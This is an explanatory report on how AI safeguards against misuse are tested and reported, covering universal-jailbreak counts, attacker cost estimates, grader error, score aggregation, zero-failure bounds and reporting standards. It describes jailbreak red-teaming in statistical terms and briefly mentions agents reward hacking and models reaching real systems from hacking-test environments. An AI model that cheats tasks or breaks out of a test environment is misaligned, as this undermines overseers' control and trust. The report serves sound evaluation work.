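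FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. In biology, expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four categories, the numbers for Grok 4.5 were similar or higher, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5. Whether the newer model is better protected therefore depends on the category of harm.

A single score can hide an improvement in one harm category. In August 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3. F5 Labs ran a different test from FAR.AI, so the two results do not contradict each other. But someone who knew only the F5 Labs score would have no reason to suspect that protection against biological misuse had improved.

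FAR.AI's counts also miss some failures. A jailbreak that works on 53 of the 72 requests is not counted, so a model could have no universal jailbreaks and still answer many dangerous requests. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more effective against strong safeguards. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean only that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among those it tested, and one may still exist. All four companies have released newer models since July, and these results may not apply to those models.

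### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI also estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. Its headline figures are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber category alone.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable. The *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore includes a second estimate, for an attacker who tries jailbreaks one at a time. This attacker tests each on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate is higher if the working jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances of success.

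| Harm category | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber category is $206 by this method, compared with an average of $24. An attacker who skipped the quick test on 8 requests would need $954. The choice of method also changes which category looks weakest. Cyber is the cheapest category for Grok 4.5 by the average, but the most expensive of the four with a finite estimate in the table. FAR.AI found the same order of models each time it varied its assumptions, so the ranking of providers is more reliable than the dollar amounts or the ranking of categories.

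When a search finds no universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI cannot calculate the average cost of finding one. Instead, it estimates the highest rate of universal jailbreaks in its pool that is consistent with finding none in a search of that size, at 95% confidence, and calculates the cost of finding one at that rate. This lower bound is "over $14,200" for every model and category without a success, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol. A longer search that still found nothing would raise the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same.

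The bound also assumes that the attacker draws at random from FAR.AI's pool and has FAR.AI's software. An attacker with a better method might spend much less, and one without the software might spend more. FAR.AI says the figures do not represent a market price.

Its claim of a more than hundredfold gap is based on comparing the $58 average for Grok 4.5 with the $14,200 lower bound. That bound is about 87 times the median cost across categories for an attacker who tests jailbreaks one at a time ($164), and about 15 times the median for an attacker who skips the quick test. Each gap could be larger, because $14,200 is a minimum. "More than hundredfold" fairly describes one comparison, but buyers should not treat it as a measured ratio of risk.

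### Correcting for grader error

The missing biological jailbreaks are harder to interpret because FAR.AI's automated grader was worst at recognising failures in biology. Members of its red team labelled 600 answers by hand, then rechecked the 84 on which the grader had disagreed with them, without seeing the earlier labels. After this review, the grader agreed with the human labels on 89% of answers. It missed 23.6% of the true failures overall, ranging from 11.4% in cyber to 33.3% in biology.

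If the grader's errors are known, testers can correct the observed failure rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The miss rate is the share of true failures that the grader marks as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it marks as failures. With no false alarms, the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by (1 − miss rate). The last column below shows what the true failure rate would be in three of FAR.AI's categories if the observed rate were 10%.

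| Harm category | Failures missed | False alarms | True rate if the grader reports 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0 of 20 | about 15% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0 of 92 | about 11% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | about 3% |

Three categories with the same reported rate could therefore have very different true rates. False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because the grader then has many safe answers to mislabel as failures. The corrections are also uncertain. In biology, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 22.7% to 45.9%, which gives a corrected rate between 13% and 18%. In chemistry, the interval for false alarms is so wide that nearly all the observed failures could be false alarms.

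The true miss rate could be well above 33% because of how FAR.AI chose the 600 answers. For the two models that failed often, it took equal numbers of answers that the grader had marked as failures and as safe. In an ordinary test, the grader would mark many more answers as safe, and all the missed failures are among those. In biology, human reviewers found that 20 of the 40 answers marked as safe were failures. If that share held in a test where the grader reported a 10% failure rate, the true rate would be 10% plus half of the remaining 90%, or 55%. This is an extreme case, since the answers came from attacks on two weakly protected models. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by having people check a random sample of the answers marked as safe in the test they are reporting.

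Grader error also affects the count of universal jailbreaks. If the grader missed a third of the failures for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, below the required 54. One that worked on every cyber request would score about 64. The grader's misses are evidently not spread this evenly across jailbreaks, since it detected ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But it could still have missed some for Grok 4.5, and the hand-labelled sample contained no answers from that model.

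FAR.AI argues that grader error does not change its comparison of models, because the miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly equal. This is convincing for those two models. The sample included no true failures from the Claude or GPT models it covered, so the grader's miss rate for them is unknown, though it would have to miss a great many failures to explain the difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none. The argument does not extend to comparisons between harm categories, because their miss rates differ by a factor of three. The fall from ten to zero in biology is good evidence that Grok improved, but weak evidence that biology is its best-protected category.

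### Ways of combining categories

Sometimes a reader has to choose between systems that are strong in different categories. Suppose that system A fails on 1% of harmful requests in four categories and 30% in a fifth, while system B fails on 7% in all five. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 6.8% | 7% | A |
| Weighted by exposure, with 2% of harmful requests in the fifth category | 1.6% | 7% | A |
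| Weighted by severity, with failures in the fifth category ten times as bad | 21.7% | 7% | B |
| Worst category | 30% | 7% | B |
| Pass mark of 10% in every category | fails one | passes all | B |

The plain mean gives every category the same weight, even though the number of categories is often arbitrary. A is ahead only if the fifth category has less than about 21% of the weight, and with five categories it has 20%. If the testers merged two of A's strong categories into one, A's mean would rise to (1 + 1 + 1 + 30) ÷ 4 = 8.25%, and B would be ahead although neither system had changed.

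Several public rankings use averages. Scale AI's *Fortress* ranks models by their average risk score on prompts from three broad areas of harm, and shows next to that score how often each model refuses harmless requests. Enkrypt AI, a security company, publishes two scores. One is a plain average of its test results, and the other gives more weight to risks ranked higher on an industry list, although the ranking does not show how much more one risk matters than another.

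Weights based on exposure suit common harms, where the total number of failures matters. They can make a rare but catastrophic harm almost disappear from the score, as they do for A if its fifth category is biological weapons. Weights based on severity correct this, although someone has to choose them. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking that the company retired in January 2025, used a simple version that counted only failures classed as "high harm". Multiplying exposure by severity brings the score closest to expected harm, if the developer has reasonable estimates of both.

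The worst-category rule is appropriate when determined attackers can switch between categories. For unrelated harms it discards too much information, because A would rate no better than a system that fails 30% of the time in all five categories. The result is also sensitive to chance. If B's true failure rate is 7% in every category and testers send 72 requests per category, its worst observed rate will be about 10.5% on average. Adding more categories would make B look even worse, so a tester who uses this rule should show the confidence interval for the worst category.

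Setting a separate limit for each harm category prevents a good result in one from offsetting a bad result in another. The limits can also differ, for example 10% for spam and 0.5% for nerve agents. However, a system passes whether it is just below a limit or far below it, so a developer who has met the limit has little reason to improve further. Someone also has to justify the limits, although the weights in a single score need the same kind of justification and are harder for readers to see.

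Some rules add up scores but limit how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The draft scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on the ability it gives an attacker, the range of tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and to use. The ability gained limits how low or high the overall rating can be, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools cannot earn a high rating just because anyone can use it. A tester could apply the same idea to whole systems, for example by ruling out a top grade for any system that fails too often on requests about biological weapons.

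### How AILuminate grades systems

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops standard tests for AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots with single prompts in American English. The prompts cover 12 harm categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation, and advice on health or elections. A group of AI graders decides whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the decisions. Each system gets an overall grade, meant for non-experts, and a grade for each category, meant for people who need to know where it is weak. There are five possible grades, from Poor to Excellent.

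The grades are partly relative. According to MLCommons, a system graded Very Good performed somewhat better than a reference system. If MLCommons later chose a stronger reference system, an unchanged product could receive a lower grade. The grades help a buyer compare products, but they don't show how often a product fails or how severe its failures are.

MLCommons has also used the grades to show how much protection systems lose under attack. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, it graded 39 systems on plain prompts and again on prompts with known jailbreaks. No system was graded Excellent on plain prompts or above Good under attack. The grade fell for 35 of the 39 systems, by one level for 29 and by two for six. Five systems dropped from Good to Poor. A buyer who saw only the grades for plain prompts would have thought these five were as safe as any other system graded Good.

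Even the four systems that kept their grade may have become less safe, because a failure rate can rise without crossing the boundary between two grades. To make such changes visible, MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable answers on plain prompts minus the share under attack, for each category and overall. Reports need to give both rates alongside the gap, as with any absolute difference. Maple and colleagues' 2026 version of the jailbreak benchmark has eleven categories instead of twelve, so its overall results are not directly comparable with those of AILuminate 1.0.

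### One grade or a profile

The case for a single grade is that buyers have to make a single decision. A small firm choosing a chatbot may not have anyone who can interpret twelve failure rates with confidence intervals. Without a grade from testers, the firm will probably rely on something worse, such as a headline figure from the seller. Public grades also make companies easier to compare, which can push them to improve. FAR.AI hopes that governments will use a minimum standard for safeguards when they buy AI systems, which is in effect a pass-or-fail grade.

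A profile, meaning a separate result for each harm category, is useful because the best system often depends on the harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports separate failure rates for chemical weapons misuse, biological weapons misuse and "reward hacking", where an agent cheats to complete a task. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, these rates were 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the most resistant to prompt injection, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for reward hacking. A company whose agents read email from strangers could reasonably choose a different model from one whose agents write software unsupervised.

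A single grade also changes developers' incentives. If the grade is an average, the easiest way to raise it may be to improve categories that are already strong, and the weakest category could stay weak for years. Separate results for each category show which ones developers have improved.

Each buyer can reach a single decision using pass marks suited to its own use. A firm that offers homework help could set strict pass marks for self-harm and sexual content, and a looser one for copyright. If system A's weak category is copyright and 30% is within the firm's limit, the firm should choose A, but if the weak category is self-harm, it should choose B. Choosing by average score would lead the firm to A in both cases. Testers could publish pass marks for a few common uses, such as schools, banks and software development, so that firms without their own experts would still get a simple answer.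 A general grade is most defensible when it certifies that a system has met a published minimum in every category, because a system with even one serious weakness would then not receive it.

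## How to state confidence in partial protection

A certificate that a system meets a minimum in every harm category is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the minimum is a failure rate below 5%, and a system fails on 2 of 100 fraud requests. Its true failure rate could still be above 5% for three reasons. The 100 requests may happen to be ones that the system handles well (chance variation). The grader may have missed some harmful answers (measurement error). The test may also not resemble real use, because fraudsters word their requests differently from testers or because someone later invents a better attack.

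A confidence interval covers only chance variation. In this example, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. If the testers sent 1,000 requests and saw 20 failures, the interval would narrow to 1.3% to 3.1%, and the system would seem to pass comfortably. But a grader that misses a third of harmful answers would still miss a third, and 1,000 requests by the same writers could differ just as much from a fraudster's.

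### Doubts that a larger sample does not remove

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares several defences against jailbreaks, using an AI model as the grader. The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Most of these refusals (197) came from a single type of attack, and 152 of those 197 attacks had succeeded. The grader was therefore most likely to refuse when the safeguard had failed. Counting its refusals as safe answers would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected defence.

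The attack succeeded 75% of the time against one of the defences, a prompt that encourages the model to refuse. That figure could be as low as 68% or as high as 77%, depending on how one counts the answers that the grader refused to mark. This range is almost as wide as the 95% confidence interval for the model with no defence, 69% to 79%. A report should give both ranges, because more test cases would narrow the confidence interval but not the range due to unmarked answers, as long as the grader kept refusing at the same rate.

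How closely a test resembles real use is harder to quantify. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advised other developers in November 2026 to test longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. A test of single messages can't measure how much worse the model would do by the fifth, so the developer can only state how the test differs from real use and which way that difference probably shifts the result.

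More precise evidence is often less realistic. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI coding tools, identifies the strongest claim that each type of evidence can support. Hand-picked examples show only that something is possible in those examples. A large controlled benchmark can compare systems more precisely than a small trial in real use, but the trial is better evidence of what will happen in practice. A developer with both should report the results separately, because averaging them would hide which uncertainty each one reduces.

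### What zero failures can show

Testers sometimes find no failures at all. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and the size of the test determines how far above. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is:

(1 − p)^n

The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a test without failures would be even less likely. Solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

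upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses 72 requests in each of five categories, with a quick first test on 8 of them, and these test sets show how much the bound depends on what one counts. Suppose a system fails on none of the requests.

| Test with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
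|---|---|
| All 360 cases pooled | 0.8% |
| 72 cases in one category | 4.1% |
| 72 cases in each of five categories, all five bounds together | 6.2% |
| 8 cases in one category | 31% |

The pooled bound of 0.8% applies to the five categories mixed in equal parts. A system that never fails in four categories but fails 4.1% of the time in the fifth has a pooled failure rate of 0.8%, and it would complete this test without a failure one time in 20. A reader worried about the fifth category needs the bound of 4.1%.

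The 6.2% bound is meant to hold for all five categories at once. Each category's separate bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so if the categories are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 23%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, testers can allow each category only a 1% chance, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/72), or 6.2%. A developer that claims "below 4.1% in every category" is claiming slightly more than this evidence supports.

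Small subgroups are common in practice. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a study of software that protects AI agents, breaks down 1,050 attack outcomes by type of risk, into subgroups of five to ninety cases. Attackers succeeded in 105 cases overall, or 10%. A subgroup with no successful attacks would show 0% whatever its size, but the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3.3% for ninety cases and 45% for five. The study also pools results from five AI models, so a subgroup of five may be a single attack tried once on each model.

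In the formula, *n* is the number of independent cases. If 72 requests are really 12 questions, each reworded six times, and the system treats all six versions alike, *n* is closer to 12 and the bound rises from 4.1% to 22%. Sending the same request ten times does not make ten independent cases either. If the grader misses a third of failures, the bound for 72 independent cases with no recorded failure also rises, to about 6.1%.

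Readers can also mistake the bound for an estimate. An upper bound of 4.1% is compatible with a true rate of 4% or of one in a million. Testers need 299 independent cases without a failure to show that a rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Few test sets are large enough for a harm where one failure in a thousand would be unacceptable, so the developer needs other evidence.

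### Why the bound does not apply to a search by attackers

The zero-failure bound assumes that testers draw cases at random from a defined set and that one result does not affect the next. Attackers meet neither condition, because they choose each attempt based on the result of the last one.

Anthropic's red teams, for example, found no universal jailbreak for its newer classifier system in roughly 1,700 hours. Treating each hour as a case gives an upper bound of 0.18% per hour. If the next attacker searches as the red teams did and every hour is equally promising, someone who spends 100 hours has at most a 16% chance of success. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker with a new method, who might succeed on the first day.

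*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) draws the right conclusion, which is to treat red-team results as evidence about the search that took place. A developer should then describe that search: how many people took part and what skills they had, how long they spent, which tools and accounts they could use, and what counted as success. It should also mention near misses. An invented example might read:

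> Six professional red-teamers spent a total of 300 hours looking for jailbreaks, using automated attack software and accounts that we did not ban. Their best one worked on three of our ten questions.

This should somewhat reassure readers who are worried about amateurs, but nobody has tested the protection against a government laboratory.

The formula can be useful again if testers count people instead of attempts. Suppose a developer recruits 40 people without laboratory training, gives each of them 20 hours and keeps them from sharing ideas. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed in 20 hours is 7.2%. This bound holds however cleverly each person searches, because each person counts as one case. But it applies only to people like the recruits, who may be less motivated than real attackers, and it no longer holds once somebody posts a working jailbreak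 online.

### One success and many failed attempts

Although one verified bypass proves that a safeguard has a gap, failed attempts cannot prove that it has none, however many there are, because the next attempt may be of a kind nobody has tried.

This asymmetry affects how much evidence a decision requires. In an example from *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a model provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may be enough to restrict access, and a precise failure rate would add little, because the question was whether the model could do it at all. Releasing the model requires much more evidence. *The Illusion of Evaluation* says the decision-maker should state the proposed action, the claim that would justify it, the kind of attacker, the test budget, the acceptable level of uncertainty and the routes of attack that remain untested.

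The word "verified" matters because graders raise false alarms and a convincing answer may be wrong. Even a genuine success shows only that the gap exists, not how many people could find it or how long they would need. A headline such as "researchers break the safeguards" could describe ten minutes' work or seven hours of an expert's time.

Failed searches still count for something, and how much depends on whether the search would have found a gap if there was one. Suppose that a tester starts out 95% sure that a new system has a universal jailbreak, and thinks that a certain red team would find it 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If the team finds nothing, the probability that a jailbreak exists falls to:

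0.95 × 0.10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 66%

If the team would find a universal jailbreak only 30% of the time when one exists, finding none lowers the probability that one exists to 93%. Both teams could still publish the same sentence saying they found no universal jailbreak.

The high starting figure is reasonable because the UK AI Security Institute has an unbroken record of finding such jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues also report that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. For a failed search to be persuasive, a developer must therefore show that the searchers were good at finding gaps. The developer could leave a known weakness in a test version without telling the red team, then report whether they found it. Finding it would be only modest evidence of their skill, since a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural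 one, but a team that missed it could hardly claim to have searched thoroughly.

### Words for likelihood and words for confidence

When testers cannot calculate a probability, they usually describe it in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has two separate scales for this. Its likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, while its confidence scale, which has five levels from "very low" to "very high", describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

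AI developers could use the same distinction. A deployer who reads "A novice is very unlikely to get past the filter (low confidence)" would know to pay for more tests, but might go ahead if the same sentence ended with "high confidence". If the developer merges likelihood and confidence into one phrase, such as "limited risk", a reader cannot tell a well-tested safeguard from one that nobody has examined closely.

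Likelihood words also need numbers, because organisations define them differently. The table shows the narrowest term that fits each probability on the IPCC's scale and on a 2016 NATO standard for intelligence reports.

| Probability | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | exceptionally unlikely | highly unlikely |
| 5% | very unlikely | highly unlikely |
| 35% | about as likely as not | unlikely |
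| 62% | about as likely as not | likely |
| 95% | very likely | highly likely |

An experiment with undergraduate science students, described in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, confirmed that lay readers use probability words differently from the IPCC. Budescu (2016), a psychologist who led several later experiments, found in every sample that people took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely."

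Budescu's team also tested remedies. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes the experiment, in which one group read the IPCC's sentences without guidance, a second could look up the official definitions at any time, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each phrase. Definitions do little good if readers don't look them up, and participants in one online survey opened the table of definitions only about one time in eight.

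Readers understand probability terms better when the numbers are in the sentence itself than when they are in a separate table. In a study across 24 countries, one group saw the IPCC's statements with its table of definitions, and the other saw the numbers beside the words. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that 27% of the first group understood the statements as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of the second. Most of the second group still gave a different range, and Budescu suggested that they may have mixed in their own opinion of how probable the event was. Readers of a safety report may do the same if they already trust or distrust the company. The statements were about the climate, so the size of the effect could differ for AI, but an AI developer loses nothing by writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

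### "Very low" and "cannot rule out"

Developers' risk reports in 2026 use ambiguous phrases such as "very low" and "cannot rule out". A "very low" risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million. It could refer to each request, each attacker or each year, and it could mean the total risk or only what the system adds to existing risk. Because risk combines probability with severity, the phrase might also describe a fairly probable but minor harm. The IPCC's scale would not solve this, because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, the difference between 1% and 0.001% matters more than any other on the scale. A developer should give a range and a period, for example "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year".

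"Cannot rule out" does not state a probability. After any finite search, it is true of every gap that nobody has found, so it carries almost no information on its own. But it can also describe a risk serious enough to act on. In 2025, some companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

The missing information is why the developer cannot rule the harm out. The model may have performed nearly well enough to be dangerous, or the test may have been too small to tell. "The model completed seven of the nine steps, so we assume that it can help a novice" calls for stronger safeguards. "We tested only two of the nine steps" calls for a better test, and perhaps for safeguards in the meantime. (Both sentences are invented.)

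### Confidence in a whole safety case

The decision to release a system depends on a series of claims, each of which adds some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how these doubts add up. It distinguishes a claim from confidence in the claim, and compares the developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in this forecast." The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and would mean the same if the forecast were for rain.

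A single report on a safeguard could use "95%" to mean three different things: the share of requests the safeguard blocked, the level of a confidence interval, and the developer's confidence that the whole argument is right. A report that uses more than one of these should label each figure with what it refers to.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a safety case which argues that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through hacking. This part had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them to hold. If the components are independent, overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. To reach 95% overall, they needed 99.3% in every component:

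0.993^7 ≈ 95%

A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each component and gives nearly the same answer, since 7 × 0.7% is about 5%. If confidence in each component were 95%, multiplying the seven together would give only 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% confidence in a component that depends on a judgement about the future, and they expect a full safety case, which has many more components, to be harder still.

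Overall confidence depends on how the supporting arguments are combined. If two arguments each support the conclusion with 80% confidence, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. For example, a developer could combine a test of novices with evidence that the model lacks a necessary skill. But if both relied on the same faulty grader, they could fail together.

A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is weaker but much easier to support. This gives developers a reason to be candid about partial protection, because a company can be more confident that it stops most novices than that it stops everybody.

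There is no agreement on whether to put a number on confidence in a whole argument. Such a number can look more exact than the judgement behind it, and Barrett and colleagues themselves found credible numbers hard to produce. They tried using several AI models as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel can make the same mistake every time. Standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance each level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI, so "95% confident" may mean different things at different companies.

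Barrett and colleagues still think the exercise is worthwhile because it helps developers see which doubts matter most. A rough figure such as "about 80%" also has an advantage over "fairly confident", since readers can later check how often claims given that figure turned out to be true.

### Writing the sentence

Suppose that the developer of Larch 3, the invented assistant whose filters should stop people without laboratory training from getting instructions for biological weapons, writes this:

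> Extensive testing found no successful attacks, so we consider the risk of biological misuse very low, although we cannot rule it out.

The sentence does not identify the attackers, the amount of testing or the size of the risk, and nothing that happened later could prove it wrong. If the testing was the trial with 40 recruits, the developer could write instead:

> We are about 80% confident that the filters on Larch 3 will stop at least nine in ten people without laboratory training from getting instructions for a biological weapon within 20 hours. We base this on a test in which none of the 40 such people we recruited succeeded. This claim expires on 1 September 2026, and we will withdraw it sooner if anyone publishes a universal jailbreak, if we change the filters or if we find an error in the test.

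The rewritten version states the harm, the actor, the effect, the evidence, the confidence, the expiry date and what would change the judgement. The scope statement next to it would list the languages and the interface.

The 80% figure is lower than the sample alone would justify. If one in ten such people could succeed, the chance that all 40 recruits would fail is 1.5%. The developer lowers its confidence because the grader may have missed a success and because real attackers may try harder than recruits. It should explain this adjustment in a sentence or two, so that a reader who thinks the recruits are a poorer stand-in for real attackers can lower the figure further.

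A claim of partial protection must also identify which safeguard provides it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, tested controls that a deployer might add to another company's model. Two combinations seemed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 percentage points of this effect, and the two added controls for −4.3 and 0. In a further test, the share of harmless requests blocked could have been as high as 51.8% for one combination and 40.9% for the other, above the 20% limit. The study therefore claims only that the provider's system could tell the two kinds of request apart on this benchmark, and explicitly not that the added controls protect anyone.

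A claim of partial protection needs an expiry date because the system can change without outsiders noticing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and finds that none published enough for an outsider to connect a safety test to the system that users reach. Attack methods also improve, so the date should be sooner for a harm where new jailbreaks appear every few weeks than for one where an expert needs months to find a jailbreak. When the date passes, the developer has to test again or stop making the claim.

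Evaluators can discover errors in a test long after publishing the results. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks what happens if an evaluator discovers, three months later, that it configured a test wrongly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which a model had reached real systems from a test environment. An evaluator can tell its customers whose results to distrust only if it has recorded which configuration each run used.

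Claims with an expiry date and a stated confidence also let readers judge the developer over time. If a company publishes 20 claims at 80% confidence, about four should fail before they expire. If ten fail, readers should trust its next 20 less. One new jailbreak could defeat several claims at once, so a single bad month is weak evidence against the developer. The record is meaningful only if somebody keeps attacking the system, because an untested claim will always appear to have held.

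## What reporting standards ask and what developers publish

The main standards for reporting on AI safeguards do not require a developer to publish a claim as specific as the one about Larch 3. Most of them are voluntary, and the strictest covers a report sent to a regulator. Developers therefore largely decide how much the public learns about partial protection.

### Which standards bind developers

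The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, these duties apply only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. Companies can also demonstrate compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the Code does not conclusively prove it. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or recall it were due to start on 2 August 2026.

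A company that signs the Code must write a Model Report before it places a model on the market, and send it to the European AI Office. The Office must follow the Act's confidentiality rules, so it may know much more about a safeguard's weaknesses than the product's users do.

The other standards have no legal force. The UK AI Security Institute published a template alongside its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards and encourages developers to use both. STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who come mostly from research organisations, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. NIST describes its guideline on misuse risk as voluntary, and the January 2025 version is a second public draft.

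Newer guidance mostly concerns what models can do, rather than how well safeguards restrain them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on running automated tests and reporting their results. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the EU, published guidance with the same focus. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* leaves out the interpretation of results and safeguard testing, even automated tests of refusals, though the network may cover these subjects later.

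### Stating what a safeguard should do

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers begin by setting a requirement for their safeguards. For example, a developer whose usage policy forbids malicious hacking would require its safeguards to prevent users from hacking with the model. The developer should ideally also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. It should then list its safeguards, gather evidence that they work and plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken them. Finally, it should decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough to show that the safeguards meet the requirement. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, and sees value in publishing the resulting justification, with redactions if necessary.

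A requirement to "prevent" misuse is hard to apply to safeguards that only partly work. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so no developer meets such a requirement if it is read literally. A developer could instead write a requirement that allows for degrees, such as this one with an invented figure: "The safeguards must keep people without security training from getting working attack code for at least 100 hours." Evidence could then show whether the safeguards meet it.

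NIST asks for similar information in a "threat profile", which identifies the attacker, the harmful task, how the model would help and how harm would follow. It also advises developers to publish how their safeguards differ between distribution channels. A deployer would then learn, for instance, that OpenAI's misalignment monitor can pause a conversation in ChatGPT but not in every use of the Responses API. Signatories to the EU Code must describe how safeguards and risks differ between versions of a model, and list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.

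A list of topics to refuse doesn't show which harms the safeguards leave out. The Code comes closest to requiring a list of those omissions in its provision that signatories describe the limitations of their safety measures. Its only example is a technical side effect, in which training on examples of bad behaviour makes later cases harder to detect. A developer could reasonably conclude that only technical weaknesses need reporting, and never mention that a filter doesn't cover an entire kind of harm.

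### Which safeguards were on during a test

A result is hard to interpret if the reader does not know which safeguards were active. One of the 28 criteria in STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers this. Each criterion is worth half a point at the minimum level and one point at full credit. To reach the minimum, a report must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get past them. Full credit requires some account of how hard they tried, or why they didn't try. If the model refused test questions, the report should also disclose how much this affected the result.

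Three invented sentences show the difference:

| Score | What the report says |
|---|---|
| 0 | "The model scored below our threshold on questions about laboratory work." |
| 0.5 | "Refusal training and the output filter were active, and we tried to bypass both." |
| 1 | "Refusal training and the output filter were active. We spent 60 hours trying to bypass them, and the model still refused 12 of the 200 questions." |

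Those 12 refusals could change the conclusion. Suppose the developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and the model answers 114 of the other 188 questions correctly. (These numbers are also invented.) The model scores 57% and seems safe if refusals count as wrong answers, but it scores 60.6% if they are excluded. The lower score mixes the model's ability with its tendency to refuse, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak will get past the refusals.

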